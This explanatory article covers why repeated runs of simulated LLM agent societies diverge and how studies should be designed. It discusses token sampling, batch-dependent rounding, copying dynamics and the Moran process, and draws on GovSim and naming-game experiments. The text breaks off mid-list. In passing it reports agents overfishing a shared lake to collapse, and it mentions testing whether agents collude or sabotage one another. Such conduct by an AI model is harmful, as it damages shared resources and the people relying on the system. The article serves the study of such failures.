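# Variation between runs and statistical design in simulated AI agent societies

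## What is a simulated agent society, and what can one run of it show?

A simulated agent society is a computer program in which several AI agents, each running on a large language model, share an environment and act on it and on each other over many rounds. Researchers choose the starting state and the rules, run the program, and look at what the group did as a whole, such as whether it used up a common resource, settled on a convention or broke its own laws. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) surveys the field and distinguishes society simulation from two narrower kinds of work, imitating individual people and running small teams of agents with a fixed job such as writing software.

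Much of this literature uses the agents as cheap stand-ins for people, and the main concern is whether a language model behaves enough like a person. Safety researchers usually study the agents themselves. If companies set groups of agents to work side by side, it is worth knowing how those groups behave, whether or not people would behave the same way. Both uses share the difficulty that the same program, run twice, can produce two different histories.

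### From a language model to a society

A language model takes a text and computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. The program turns the scores into probabilities, draws one token, adds it to the text and starts over. If token $i$ has score $z_i$, its probability is

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

where $T$ is the *temperature*, a setting that the researcher picks. Suppose an agent has to name its catch of fish and only two words are in play, "ten" with a score of 2 and "thirty" with a score of 1. At a temperature of 1 the model writes "ten" 73% of the time, and at 0.5 it does so 88% of the time. At zero the formula breaks down, and the program simply takes the highest-scoring token at every step.

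An agent is a language model plus the code around it. *ODD+LLM* (Downes, Milletich and Hirst, 2026) describes the code's work step by step. The code assembles a prompt from standing instructions (the system prompt), a persona, part of the agent's history, a description of the world's current state and a request for an answer in a certain form. The model samples a reply. The code then tries to read a legal move out of the reply, and may reject it and ask again. The agent's memory is text that the code stores and pastes into later prompts. Tools are functions that the agent can call by writing their names. The simulated town in *Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), built at the company Emergence AI, has more than 120 tools, from sending a message to voting at the town hall.

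The shared world can be very simple. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GovSim, in which five agents fish a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month the agents submit their catches privately, the program carries out all the catches at once and publishes them, and the agents talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton cap, so a full lake can sustain a total catch of 50 tons a month, or ten per agent. If the stock falls below 5 tons, the lake collapses for good; otherwise the simulation stops after twelve months. The program logs these events, and researchers analyse the log afterwards.

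One agent's output becomes another agent's input through the catches and the talk, so a single sampled word can affect interactions much later in the run. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes how an output turns into an action, a message, a memory or a social signal, any of which can enter later interactions.

### Ten agents and a lake

In an invented example with a larger lake, ten agents share 200 tons of fish. The fish left after each month's catch double, up to a limit of 200 tons. The program stops after twelve months or as soon as the lake is empty. The group can safely take 100 tons from a full lake, or ten tons per agent.

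On Monday a researcher runs the program. The agents take ten tons each, agree in their first discussion to continue, and the lake is still full at the end of the year. On Tuesday she runs it again without changing anything. This time three of the agents take thirty tons each in the first month. The group takes 160 tons in total, and the remaining 40 double to 80. In the discussion, everyone agrees to cut back to eight tons each, which adds up to the entire lake, so the program stops in month two.

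Monday and Tuesday are two *runs*, or complete executions from the starting state to the end. They belong to the same *condition* because they use the same model, prompts, rules and population. Tuesday's run is a *replicate* of Monday's, meaning another independent run of the same condition. The number of months the lake lasted is a *macro-outcome*, a result measured on the whole society, and *between-run variance* is how much that number differs among replicates. The logs contain 140 catches, 120 from Monday and 20 from Tuesday, but the catches within a run depend on each other. For a claim about societies, the *unit of analysis*, or what counts as one independent observation, is the run, so she has two observations. Treating the 140 catches as independent would be *pseudoreplication*.

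A simulation also makes random choices of its own, such as the order in which agents speak. These come from a random-number generator, which starts from a number called the *seed*, so the same seed gives the same speaking order. In *The Energy Society*, Hansen, Tonini and colleagues (2026) put five agents in a small economy where generating text uses energy and answering exam questions earns it. In one condition each agent was to maximise its own energy, and in the other the group's. Both conditions used the same five seeds, so the agents met the same questions on the same days. A seed for the question list does not by itself fix the words that the models sample.

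Published studies combine these settings differently. Piatti and colleagues ran GovSim at temperature zero with five seeds. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) used the same simulation at a temperature of 0.8, with five complete runs per condition.

### Why safety researchers build societies

Most tests of AI agents give one agent a bounded task and score it within minutes or hours. Akkil and colleagues object that real deployments may run for weeks among other agents, and that a short test leaves no time for behaviour to drift, coalitions to form, or one company's agents to influence another's. They want safety analysis to cover the whole deployed system. In their demonstration, the outcomes of five towns with identical roles but different models ranged from stable self-government to the loss of the entire population.

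GovSim provides good evidence for the part of this argument about numbers of agents. One agent can catch 20 tons without damaging the lake, but five such catches empty it. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) provides a clearer example. When all five agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from OpenAI, the lake collapsed in the first month. When one GPT-4o-mini agent joined four agents running on DeepSeek-V3, a larger Chinese model, the lake lasted the full twelve months in every run, a difference that no test of GPT-4o-mini alone could have predicted. The GPT-4o-mini agent still overfished at first, but it cut its catch after the others proposed a limit.

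The claim that some failures need weeks to develop is less secure. The models that fail in GovSim mostly ruin the lake in the first month or two, largely because the agents cannot talk until they have fished once. Akkil and colleagues themselves report that their five towns had visibly diverged within the first week of the fifteen-day simulation. Slower failures are plausible, since errors in memory can accumulate, but these results do not establish them.

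### Four kinds of claim

A study of an agent society can end in quite different sorts of statement. Taking the lake as the example:

- An *existence claim* is that something can happen. Ten agents running on this model can empty the lake.
- A *frequency claim* is that it happens at a certain rate. They empty it in about a third of runs.
- A *comparison claim* is that two conditions differ. They empty it less often when they can talk.
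- An *absence claim* is that something does not happen. They never empty it if the prompt states the safe catch.

Tuesday's run shows that the agents can empty the lake under the condition tested, and later runs in which the lake survives don't change that. This existence claim still needs support from the run's log, because some programs enter a default move when they cannot read a model's reply, and a lake emptied by default moves is not evidence about the model. Downes and colleagues reviewed 28 published simulations and found no figure for unreadable replies in 25 of the 27 where the question applied, though only one person did the coding.

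*From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2026) argues for a stricter standard. Even exploratory work, which only proposes hypotheses, should show a pattern that holds across seeds, reworded prompts and different models. This standard is meant for simulations of human societies, where one odd run is poor evidence about people. A study of the agents themselves can still report one odd run as a fact about those agents.

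A single run gives almost no information about how often an outcome occurs. If a shared resource collapses in the only run, the standard 95% confidence interval for the collapse rate stretches from 2.5% to 100%. Piatti and colleagues ran GPT-4 in three versions of GovSim (fish, pasture and river pollution) with five seeds each, and the resource survived in one of the 15 runs (6.7%). The other four runs of that version collapsed, even though all five used the same condition and temperature zero. A team that had done only the surviving run could have reported that GPT-4 manages shared resources well.

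Suppose the researcher runs the lake once with discussion and once without, and only the silent group empties it. The difference could be due to chance. If discussion had no effect and the lake collapsed half the time either way, the two runs would still end differently, and discussion would appear to matter, with probability $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} \times \tfrac{1}{2} = \tfrac{1}{2}$.

Actual simulations can vary this much. Downes and colleagues simulated a naming game in which 24 agents meet in pairs and score points for choosing the same one of two letters, M or Q. In their baseline condition, 7 of 20 runs settled on M and 13 on Q. Two of those runs picked at random would disagree 48% of the time, although nothing in their setup differs. Some conditions vary far less. All fifteen of Piatti and colleagues' runs with Llama-3-8B, a small open model from Meta, collapsed in the first month.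 One run would have given the right picture, but confirming that required the other fourteen.

People responsible for safety would most like to make **claims of absence**, such as that the agents do not collude or do not sabotage each other. One run is weak evidence for such a claim. Monday's run contained no collapse, but Tuesday's did. When an event does not occur in a single run, the 95% confidence interval for its probability still extends from zero to 97.5%.

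An event may be absent from every run because the simulation does not allow it, and more runs alone cannot fix that. GovSim stops at month twelve, so it cannot record a collapse in month thirteen. Hansen and colleagues' basic economy had no sabotage action, so its logs could not have contained sabotage of that kind however often they ran it. When they added a cheap sabotage action in a separate variant, the agents rarely chose it.

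### Three ways of repeating a study

The usual words for repeating a study are easy to misread. The National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) notes that disciplines use "reproducibility" and "replicability" in different and sometimes contradictory ways. The computing society ACM swapped its definitions of the two in 2020, as *New Changes to Badging Terminology* explains. ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* now calls a result reproducible if an independent group gets it with the original authors' materials, and replicable if the group gets it with materials it made itself. "Robust" can also cause confusion, because *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research* (2020) applies it to work that reaches its result from the same data with a different analysis, including rewritten code. Plainer names avoid this confusion and leave "replicate" free to mean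 one more run of a condition.

*Re-running* means executing the original code again. Curvo and colleagues did this for GovSim, after repairing outdated software dependencies and broken setup files. They ran each setup three times, using only the fishing version, and each model passed or failed as it had in the original study. Re-running adds replicates and checks that the published code gives the published result, but it also repeats any mistake in the code.

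*Rebuilding* means writing a new program from the published description. It can catch such mistakes and exposes choices that the description left open. Downes and colleagues rebuilt an earlier naming game study, but used a different model and a temperature of 0.7 instead of 0.5. If their results differ from the original, the cause could be the description, the model or the temperature.

*Robustness testing* means deliberately changing the setup to see whether the result holds. Each change is called a *perturbation*. Curvo and colleagues translated the prompts into Japanese, and in another test replaced the fish with household rubbish that the agents had to clear, keeping the arithmetic the same. GPT-4o-mini agents, whose fish stock had collapsed in the first month, kept the house liveable for twelve months in every run. Their failure with the fish therefore did not show that GPT-4o-mini agents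 are generally unable to manage a shared resource. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) calls for systematic tests like these, because without them a collective outcome may reflect an arbitrary choice of model, prompt or protocol.

Any attempt to repeat an experiment also needs multiple runs. If a condition ends in collapse half the time, a colleague who re-runs the original code once has an even chance of seeing no collapse, which would appear to refute an accurate report of one.

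## Why do two runs of the same setup come out differently?

Two runs of the same setup start from the same code, prompts and settings, so any difference between them must arise while they run. It can come from the random sampling of tokens, rounding in the model's arithmetic, the order in which agents act, the time tools take, or live data such as news. Any of these can change a word in one agent's message, and other agents then respond to the changed message.

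### Sampling and rounding

At any temperature above zero, random sampling alone can make two runs differ. The agent that writes "ten" rather than "thirty" 73% of the time at a temperature of 1 picks the same word in two runs with probability $0.73^2 + 0.27^2$, or about 61%. At a temperature of 0.5, the two runs agree 79% of the time. If ten agents each make this choice once at 0.5, two runs match on all ten choices only about 9% of the time.

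Runs differ even at temperature zero, where many researchers expect them to be identical because there is no random draw. The scores come from very long sums, and the computer rounds as it adds, so the order of the additions affects the result. For example, if the computer keeps three significant digits, 1000 + 4 rounds to 1000, and adding another 4 gives 1000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1000 + 8 rounds to 1010.

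*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines, argues that the order of addition changes between runs of the same program mainly because the batch size changes. A server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and its code splits the sums differently for different batch sizes. The batch size depends on how busy the server is, which a researcher using a hosted model can neither see nor control. The usual explanation, a version of which appears in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025), is that a graphics processor (GPU) splits each sum among parallel threads whose timing varies. The Thinking Machines post argues that this is mostly wrong for language models, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same data produces a result identical to the last bit.

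Thinking Machines gave Qwen3-235B, a large open model, the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. The most common one appeared 78 times, so two answers picked at random would match less than 8% of the time. All 1,000 answers had the same first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". With code that adds numbers in the same order whatever the batch size, all 1,000 answers were identical, which is strong evidence that batching caused the differences on that server.

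Most rounding differences have no effect on the text, because the same candidate word still scores highest. They matter when two candidates are almost tied, as *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) explains. Yuan and colleagues show two answers that diverge at such a point. In one, the model gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%. In the other, it gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%.

They also ran models at temperature zero on twelve hardware setups (two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes). On a set of competition maths problems, one small reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the setups. For two models that do not write out long reasoning, it stayed below 2 points. The usual 16-bit number format caused most of the reasoning model's variation. With 32-bit arithmetic, which rounds far more finely, its standard deviation fell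 to zero. The 9-point figure is not typical, since the same model varied by only 1 point on a set of 500 problems, even in 16-bit.

### Order, delays and live data

An agent who speaks first cannot respond to the others, so the speaking order can affect what everyone says. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (Kong, Lai and colleagues, 2026), the simulation randomly shuffles the order in which three agents talk each round. Other programs send requests for all agents at once and handle the replies as they arrive, so a brief delay at the provider can change who speaks first.

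Tool delays also vary between runs. A search that takes two seconds in one run may exceed its time limit in the next, and the agent then reads an error message instead of a result. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) names tool execution and timing as possible sources of variation but does not measure how much either contributes.

Runs that use live data can also differ because their inputs change. If agents read the news, Monday's run and Tuesday's run have different prompts, so it is hard to call them replicates of one condition. A less obvious problem is that ten runs started on the same morning share that day's headlines, so they may resemble each other more than ten runs spread over ten days would.

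### What a seed controls

How much a fixed seed helps depends on the source of the difference and on where the model runs:

| Source of difference | Same seed, researcher's own machine | Same seed, hosted model | What else helps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token sampling | Repeats if the rounding repeats | Can differ | Temperature zero, in part |
| Rounding | Can differ | Can differ with server load | Batch-invariant code; 32-bit arithmetic |
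| Speaking order drawn by the simulation | Repeats | Repeats | A separate generator for the order |
| Speaking order set by reply times | Can differ | Can differ | Waiting for all replies, then using a fixed order |
| Tool delays | Can differ | Can differ | Recorded tool results; a simulated clock |
| Live data | Differs | Differs | A saved copy of the data |

Even a seeded draw does not guarantee the same token. Suppose "ten" covers the numbers from 0 to 0.7311 and "thirty" covers the rest. The seeded generator produces 0.7310, and the agent writes "ten". If rounding moves the boundary to 0.7309 in the next run, the same draw gives "thirty".

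Two runs with the same seed can also diverge partway through. If the code cannot read a reply in one run and asks again, sampling the second reply uses extra random numbers. If the simulation takes all its random numbers from a single generator, this shifts every later draw, including those that set the speaking order.

With a hosted model, the researcher's seed controls only her own program, which decides who speaks first, which events occur and which questions come up. Some providers also accept a seed with the request, but it controls only how tokens are drawn, and which requests are batched together still depends on other customers. She can control more of the process on her own machine. Shimao, Khern-am-nuai and Kim (2026), in *Collective AI can amplify tiny perturbations into divergent decisions*, ran a group discussion on a single GPU at temperature zero, with fixed seeds and software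 settings that force repeatable arithmetic, and got exactly the same record each time. Batch-invariant code makes this possible on a shared server too, but it runs more slowly. In a speed test by Thinking Machines, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 42 seconds with the faster of two repeatable versions.

Repeating a run exactly helps researchers find errors and test what a single change does. But five identical runs are not replicates and count as only one observation, so a researcher who wants to know how much the outcome varies has to let the runs differ.

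### How one changed word spreads

Return to the ten agents at the lake and imagine two runs that are identical until the first discussion. One agent then writes "we could take ten" in the first run and "we should take ten" in the second. The difference spreads in steps:

1. The model generates the rest of the message from a different beginning, so more words may change.
2. The code adds the message to the transcript, and the other nine agents get slightly different prompts.
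3. Their token scores shift a little. At near-ties, or with an unlucky draw, they write something else as well.
4. The code stores the discussion in memory and pastes it into prompts months later.
5. Eventually one agent catches twelve tons where it caught ten in the other run. The stock is now different, and even an agent who read none of the messages has a different number in its prompt.

A rough calculation shows how unlikely two long runs are to stay identical. The figures are purely illustrative. Suppose that, as long as everything so far has been the same, each new message has a 0.1% chance of differing between the two runs. The chance that 10,000 messages all match is

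$$(1 - 0.001)^{10000} \approx e^{-10} \approx 0.00005,$$

or about 0.005%. On average the first difference would appear around message 1,000, leaving nine tenths of the run for it to spread. A small simulation is another matter. Ten agents who each send two messages a month for a year produce 240 messages, and at the same rate two runs would match completely 79% of the time.

How often two answers differ depends heavily on their length. In the Feynman test, two randomly chosen answers would differ within the first 103 tokens about 1.6% of the time, but within the full 1,000 tokens more than 92% of the time.

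### Measurements on single agents

The largest set of measurements, by Bjarnason and colleagues, comes from agents working alone. They used SWE-Bench-Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems with automated tests that check whether the agent's repair works. They combined three models with two versions of the surrounding agent code and two temperatures, and ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on all 500 problems, for a total of 60,000 attempts.

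The share of problems solved differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points between the best and worst of ten identical runs. Setting the temperature to zero did not reduce the variation. At temperature zero, the standard deviation ranged from 1.0 to 1.8 points and exceeded 1.5 points in three of the six combinations.

Each of those runs averages over 500 problems, which hides most of the variation. With one model at a temperature of 1, the agent solved 15.5% of the problems in all of five attempts and 52.9% in at least one, so it solved about 37% in some attempts but not in others. A run of a society is more like one attempt at one problem than an average over 500, so the 37% figure is a better guide to how much the results can vary between runs.

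The attempts also diverged early. For the same model with the simpler agent code, the median first difference between two attempts came at token 5 at temperature 1 and at token 56 at temperature 0. Both are within the first few percent of an attempt.

Even at temperature zero, a small early difference can change the outcome. In one example, two attempts to add a feature to Django, a widely used web framework, began with the same 93 tokens of reasoning. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first agent searched a single file, put its new code in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and succeeded.

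Bjarnason and colleagues expect runs of longer tasks to vary more, because early differences have more time to grow. This is plausible, but they did not test it by comparing tasks of different lengths.

### Committees of five agents

A group could in principle correct such accidents, for example if four members ignored a fifth member's odd remark. Shimao and colleagues examined whether groups do this. In their study, five agents discuss a policy question with three options for 20 rounds. In each round, every agent reads the scenario and up to 15 earlier arguments, then writes its own argument and states how strongly it favours each option. The study covers 12 scenarios on subjects such as health and immigration.

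When the researchers ran a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B, on their own machine, exact repeats gave identical discussions. They then wrote 20 versions of each scenario: the original, ten rewordings, and nine with only the formatting changed. They checked by hand that the facts and options stayed the same. In nearly all scenarios, the committees' preferences diverged over the rounds, and the final recommendation often changed.

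Discussion was only part of the cause. The recommendation still depended on the wording when each agent gave a single independent judgement, though often less than after 20 rounds of discussion. A weakness of the design is that every agent receives the scenario text again in every round, although the researchers describe the rewording as a change to the starting point. Some of the drift may come from this repeated exposure to the wording rather than from an early difference growing.

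To measure the drift, they averaged the five agents' preferences in each round and computed the mean distance $D(t)$ between runs. They then fitted a growth rate $\lambda$ to rounds 3 to 20, so that

$$D(t) \propto e^{\lambda t}.$$

They applied the same measure to hosted models at temperature zero, this time without changing a word, aiming for 20 runs per condition. In one health scenario, five copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini without assigned roles had a $\lambda$ of 0.022. At that rate, the distance between runs grows by a factor of about 1.5 from round 3 to round 20. Giving the agents roles, such as chair, raised $\lambda$ to 0.054, at which the distance grows by a factor of 2.5 over the same rounds. A committee of models from four companies without roles had a $\lambda$ of 0.095, which means growth by a factor of 5, but adding roles to this committee lowered $\lambda$ to 0.052.

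A single erratic model might explain why the mixed committee was unstable, since it contained different models from the uniform one. The comparison therefore doesn't establish that mixing models causes instability. The evidence on memory is more informative because only the length of memory changed. When agents saw the last 3 arguments instead of the last 15, $\lambda$ fell in all four scenarios tested. This fits the idea that differences between runs grow as agents reread and answer earlier messages.

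Shimao and Khern-am-nuai (2026), in *Low-Margin Branch Points in Deterministic LLM Deliberation*, used a much more precise disturbance and applied it only once. Their committee again had five agents running Qwen2.5-7B at temperature zero for 20 rounds, and it discussed how to fund universal health care. After confirming that the program could replay the discussion exactly, they picked out tokens where the top two candidates had nearly the same score and others where one candidate was far ahead. While the model was producing one of these tokens, they slightly shifted the model's internal numbers and checked whether any of the next ten tokens changed.

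The text changed in 604 of 5,120 trials (11.8%) at the near-ties, and in none of the 2,560 trials where one candidate was far ahead. Some of the shifts were very large, but even without the two largest sizes, the text changed in 142 of 3,840 trials at the near-ties and in none of the other 1,920. Pushing the model towards the tie changed the text in 43% of trials, while pushing it equally hard the other way changed it in 2.5%.

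The researchers then let 15 of the altered discussions continue to the end. All 15 still differed from the original in wording. In four, the agents' preferences or the decision changed, and three ended with a different final decision. Sixteen replays without any shift matched the original throughout.

The experiment shows that one altered token can change what a committee decides, but not how often this happens. The researchers selected the 15 cases, and the thousands of trials are far from independent because they come from only five agent turns in one discussion. The artificial shifts also do not imitate the rounding errors of a real server. The researchers did not test an agent on its own for comparison, so the experiment cannot show that groups amplify differences more than individuals do.

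Letting agents talk can also make their behaviour steadier. Lorè and Heydari (*Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking*, 2026) had pairs of agents play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which both do well by cooperating but each is tempted to defect. They ran 100 games per condition with small models and plotted the average cooperation rate in each round. In most conditions, the curve was smoother when agents could exchange one-sentence messages. For one model, the typical deviation from a smooth line fell from 0.37 to 0.06.

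The messages stopped a pattern that most runs shared, which is a real effect but a different one from reducing variation between runs. Random differences among 100 independent games could move the average by only about 0.05, so a deviation of 0.37 means that the games were swinging up and down together.

### Chaos or sensitivity?

Researchers often describe these results with the language of chaos theory. In mathematics, a chaotic system follows fixed rules, stays within bounds, and separates two almost identical starting points exponentially. If the initial distance is $\delta(0)$, then for a while

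$$\delta(t) \approx \delta(0)\, e^{\lambda t}, \qquad \lambda > 0,$$

however small $\delta(0)$ is. Shimao and colleagues explicitly do not claim to have proved this, and treat their $\lambda$ as a practical index of instability. Their caution is justified. Over 17 rounds the distances grew by factors of 1.5 to 5, and with so little growth it is hard to tell an exponential curve from a straight line.

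In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) make a bolder claim, reporting "hallmark signatures of chaos" in a single small model with 1.5 billion parameters. They made tiny changes to the numbers that represent a prompt, then compared the model's reasoning at temperature zero. Typically the text stayed the same for a while, and the distance between the two runs' internal states could shrink. That distance jumped when the runs first chose different tokens. Exponential curves fitted this pattern poorly, so the researchers also counted how many tokens the runs shared before they first differed.

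Such a jump suggests that a difference must reach a certain size before it affects the outcome. Agents in a society usually pass each other only text, so a rounding error has no further effect if it doesn't change any token in the message. A chaotic system has no such threshold. The experiments show that small differences can grow into different decisions, but not that agent societies are chaotic in the mathematical sense.

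### Different text, same outcome

Runs can differ in nearly every sentence and still end the same way. In 11 of the 15 altered committee discussions, the new wording changed neither the agents' stated preferences nor the decision. In the lake simulation, the program takes a single number from each agent's reply, so the stock will be the same however ten agents word their reasons for a catch of ten tons.

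Kong and colleagues found a similar gap between wording and meaning in open-ended conversation. They ran five models three times each for 1,000 rounds, with three agents and no set topic. The agents kept using new words, but runs of the same model stayed fairly close in meaning, as measured by converting the text into numerical vectors and comparing them. Raising one model's temperature from 0 to 2 increased its vocabulary about 36-fold, while the measured difference in meaning between its runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02.

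However, runs with similar meaning can still have different macro-outcomes. These conversations had no task or decision to reach, and the measure combines ten rounds of conversation into one vector. In the naming game, a run that settles on M and a run that settles on Q might look almost identical by this measure, even though the populations adopted different conventions.

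## When does the variation average out, and when does it decide the outcome?

The way agents' choices are linked largely determines whether one changed word alters the end of a run. When agents mostly decide independently, many small chance differences cancel out and replicates end up much alike. But if agents copy each other until one option has won, an early chance difference can decide the outcome for the whole group.

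If each of 100 agents in a town independently decides whether to pay a tax, with a 70% chance of paying, the number of payers averages 70, with a standard deviation between runs of $\sqrt{100 \times 0.7 \times 0.3}$, or about 4.6. About 95% of runs will have between 61 and 79 payers. In a town of 10,000, the standard deviation of the share who pay is less than half a percentage point, so the share in a single run will usually be very close to 70%.

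Now suppose the agents make the same first choice but then keep meeting in pairs until everyone does the same thing. At each meeting, a coin toss decides which one copies the other. The copying favours neither side, so the average over many runs is still 70% payers. But everybody pays in 70% of the runs and nobody pays in the other 30%, so no run ends near the average. The standard deviation between runs is now 46 percentage points, and it is the same in a town of 10,000.

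Outcomes can also form two peaks without copying. In the invented lake example, the fish lasted twelve months in Monday's run and two in Tuesday's, so the mean of seven months describes neither run. The runs split because a depleted stock grows back by fewer tons, and the same catch then does more damage the next month. In both this case and copying, a small difference reinforces itself until the society reaches a state it cannot easily leave.

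### A textbook copying model

The *Moran process*, a standard model from population genetics, lets us calculate how often a worse option beats a better one by chance, but its agents have no language or memory.

Each of $N$ agents holds one of two letters, M or Q. At each step, one random draw picks an agent as the example, and another picks an agent who copies the example's letter. An agent holding M is $r$ times as likely to be picked as the example as an agent holding Q, so $r$ is M's relative advantage. The process stops when all agents hold the same letter.

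If $i$ agents hold M, the chance that M gains an agent is proportional to $r \times i \times (N-i)$, and the chance that it loses one is proportional to $i \times (N-i)$. M therefore gains $r$ times as often as it loses, whatever the current score. Let $\pi_i$ be the probability that M eventually wins from that position. Then

$$\pi_i = \frac{r\,\pi_{i+1} + \pi_{i-1}}{r+1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \pi_{i+1} - \pi_i = \frac{1}{r}\,(\pi_i - \pi_{i-1}).$$

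Each additional supporter is worth $1/r$ times as much as the one before. Adding up these steps from $\pi_0 = 0$ to $\pi_N = 1$ gives

$$\pi_i = \frac{1 - r^{-i}}{1 - r^{-N}}, \qquad \text{and from a level start} \qquad \pi_{N/2} = \frac{1}{1 + r^{-N/2}}.$$

The table shows how often M wins in this model when the two letters start level:

| Advantage of M | 10 agents | 24 agents | 100 agents | 1,000 agents |
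|---|---|---|---|---|
| None ($r = 1$) | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% ($r = 1.01$) | 51% | 53% | 62% | 99% |
| 5% ($r = 1.05$) | 56% | 64% | 92% | over 99.9% |
| 20% ($r = 1.2$) | 71% | 90% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

When neither option has an advantage, a larger population does not remove the variation. One agent's switch matters less in a larger group. With ten agents, the first switch to M raises M's chance of winning from 50% to 60%, and with 100 agents only to 51%. But the larger group also takes much longer to agree, about 6,900 steps on average compared with 65, so these small random changes have more time to add up.

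Physicists call this *symmetry breaking*. Nothing in the starting state favours either letter, yet every run ends with one of them. It is also a simple case of *path dependence*, in which early events in a run influence how it ends. Someone who saw only the final state of one run might look for a reason M won when there was none.

When M has an advantage, the outcome depends strongly on population size. Biologists call the random part of the process *drift* and the systematic part *selection*. Drift dominates in populations smaller than about $N = 2/\ln r$, and selection in larger ones. For a 5% advantage, the changeover is at 41 agents, and M wins 73% of the time in a population of that size.

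### Twenty-four agents and ten letters

Language-model agents remember several past meetings and can weigh them in complicated ways, so we need experiments to find out whether they behave like the model. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations*, ran the naming game that Downes and colleagues later rebuilt. In the main version, 24 agents running on the same language model meet in random pairs, and the two agents each name one of ten letters at the same time. Each gains 100 points if the letters match and loses 50 if they differ. The prompt shows an agent its last five meetings but does not mention that it belongs to a population, so no agent has a reason to seek agreement beyond the current pair.

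The populations still reached agreement. A single letter took over within about 15 rounds with three of the four models, and Llama 2 took longer. The winning letter varied from run to run, though some letters won much more often than others, and the most frequent winners differed between models. These results come from 40 runs each for Llama 3 and Llama 3.1, 27 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 20 for Llama 2. Twenty runs is a small sample when ten letters can win. Even if all ten were equally likely, at least one would win five or more of the 20 runs over a third of the time.

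The researchers then used a game with only two letters, Q and M, to look for the source of the favourites. They asked each model for its first choice thousands of times with an empty memory, and none showed a statistically significant preference. But across 40 full runs per model, one letter won more often than the other with every model.

For Llama 3.1, they traced how this happened:

1. On its first move, an agent chose M 50.8% of the time.
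2. After a match it almost always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it almost always switched. M's overall share was still close to half.
3. By the third move, M's share had risen to 56.3%, because the model did not treat mirror-image histories alike. An agent that had played M against Q and then Q against M chose M 85% of the time. With the letters exchanged throughout, it chose Q only 45% of the time.

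So the preference was present in the model, but it appeared only in response to certain histories, and a test with an empty memory could not detect it. The first-move test also does not rule out a small preference. If 50.8% were the true rate, M would be about 3% more likely than Q, which is enough to win 60% of runs with 24 agents in the Moran process. The mirror-image histories are better evidence that interaction creates the bias, because the difference between them is far too large to be noise.

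Critics argued that the models might recall such games from their training data. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) answered partly by pointing out that the runs do not always settle on the same convention.

### Leaving a convention once it exists

Path dependence matters more if a society cannot easily undo its early accidents. To test this, Ashery and colleagues started populations in full agreement on one letter, then added agents who always named the other letter. The researchers looked for the smallest committed minority that could convert everyone else.

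The share of committed agents needed to dislodge a letter depended heavily on the model and on which letter was in place. Dislodging the *strong* letter, the one that wins more often from an empty start, took a larger share. Across the models and letters, the share ranged from 2% of the population to 67%. The 2% was a single agent in a population of 48. Llama 3.1 populations that started on the weak letter abandoned it with no committed agents.

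A convention of M reflects the model if the society would return to M from almost any starting point, but mostly reflects early events in the run if the society would stay on whichever letter it reached first. A single run that ends on M cannot distinguish these cases, so some runs should start from agreement on Q to test whether the society returns to M.

### What happens as the group grows

Live runs of large populations require many model calls. If 1,000 agents hold 1,000 two-agent meetings per round, ten rounds take 20,000 replies, and 1,000 such runs would take 20 million. A later study from the same group, *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026), avoided most of these calls. With two words to choose from and a memory of five meetings, an agent can be in only 1,365 memory states. The researchers recorded the model's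 choice probabilities for every state in a table and let simulated agents draw from it instead of calling the model. They checked the method against direct runs of the models and report close agreement.

This let them run each condition 1,000 times with 24 agents, for four models and eleven pairs of socially loaded words, such as "man" and "woman". The group sometimes amplified the individual agents' preference, sometimes developed a preference they had lacked, and sometimes settled on the word they had initially disfavoured. When the words were "her" and "his", agents on all four models began with nearly the same tendencies, but populations of two models settled on "her" and those of the other two on "his". The researchers call such gaps between individual and group preferences "collective misalignment", but stress that this is not misalignment with human values.

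Chance affected the outcome less in larger groups. For GPT-4o and the pair "White" and "African", where single agents were close to neutral, "African" won 59.9% of runs with 3 agents, 72.0% with 10, 98.1% with 100 and 100% (to three figures) with 1,000. A single run with 10 agents would therefore have a 28% chance of producing the less common outcome.

"White" wins less often in larger populations, as the Moran process predicts, but the drop is smaller than predicted. An advantage of about 21% would reproduce the result for ten agents. With the same advantage and 100 agents, the Moran process would give "White" fewer than one win in 10,000 runs, but it won about one in 50. The formula helps explain why population size matters, but a researcher cannot fit it to one size and trust its prediction for another.

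The size at which the outcome became certain also varied enormously. Two Llama 3.1 agents already always agreed on the same word from the pair "short" and "tall", while some variation remained in populations of about 10,000 agents running on QwQ-32B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with "Black" and "White". Other changes with size were not even gradual strengthening of the same result:

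- With "straight" and "gay", a single Llama agent preferred "straight", but groups of six or more leaned towards "gay".
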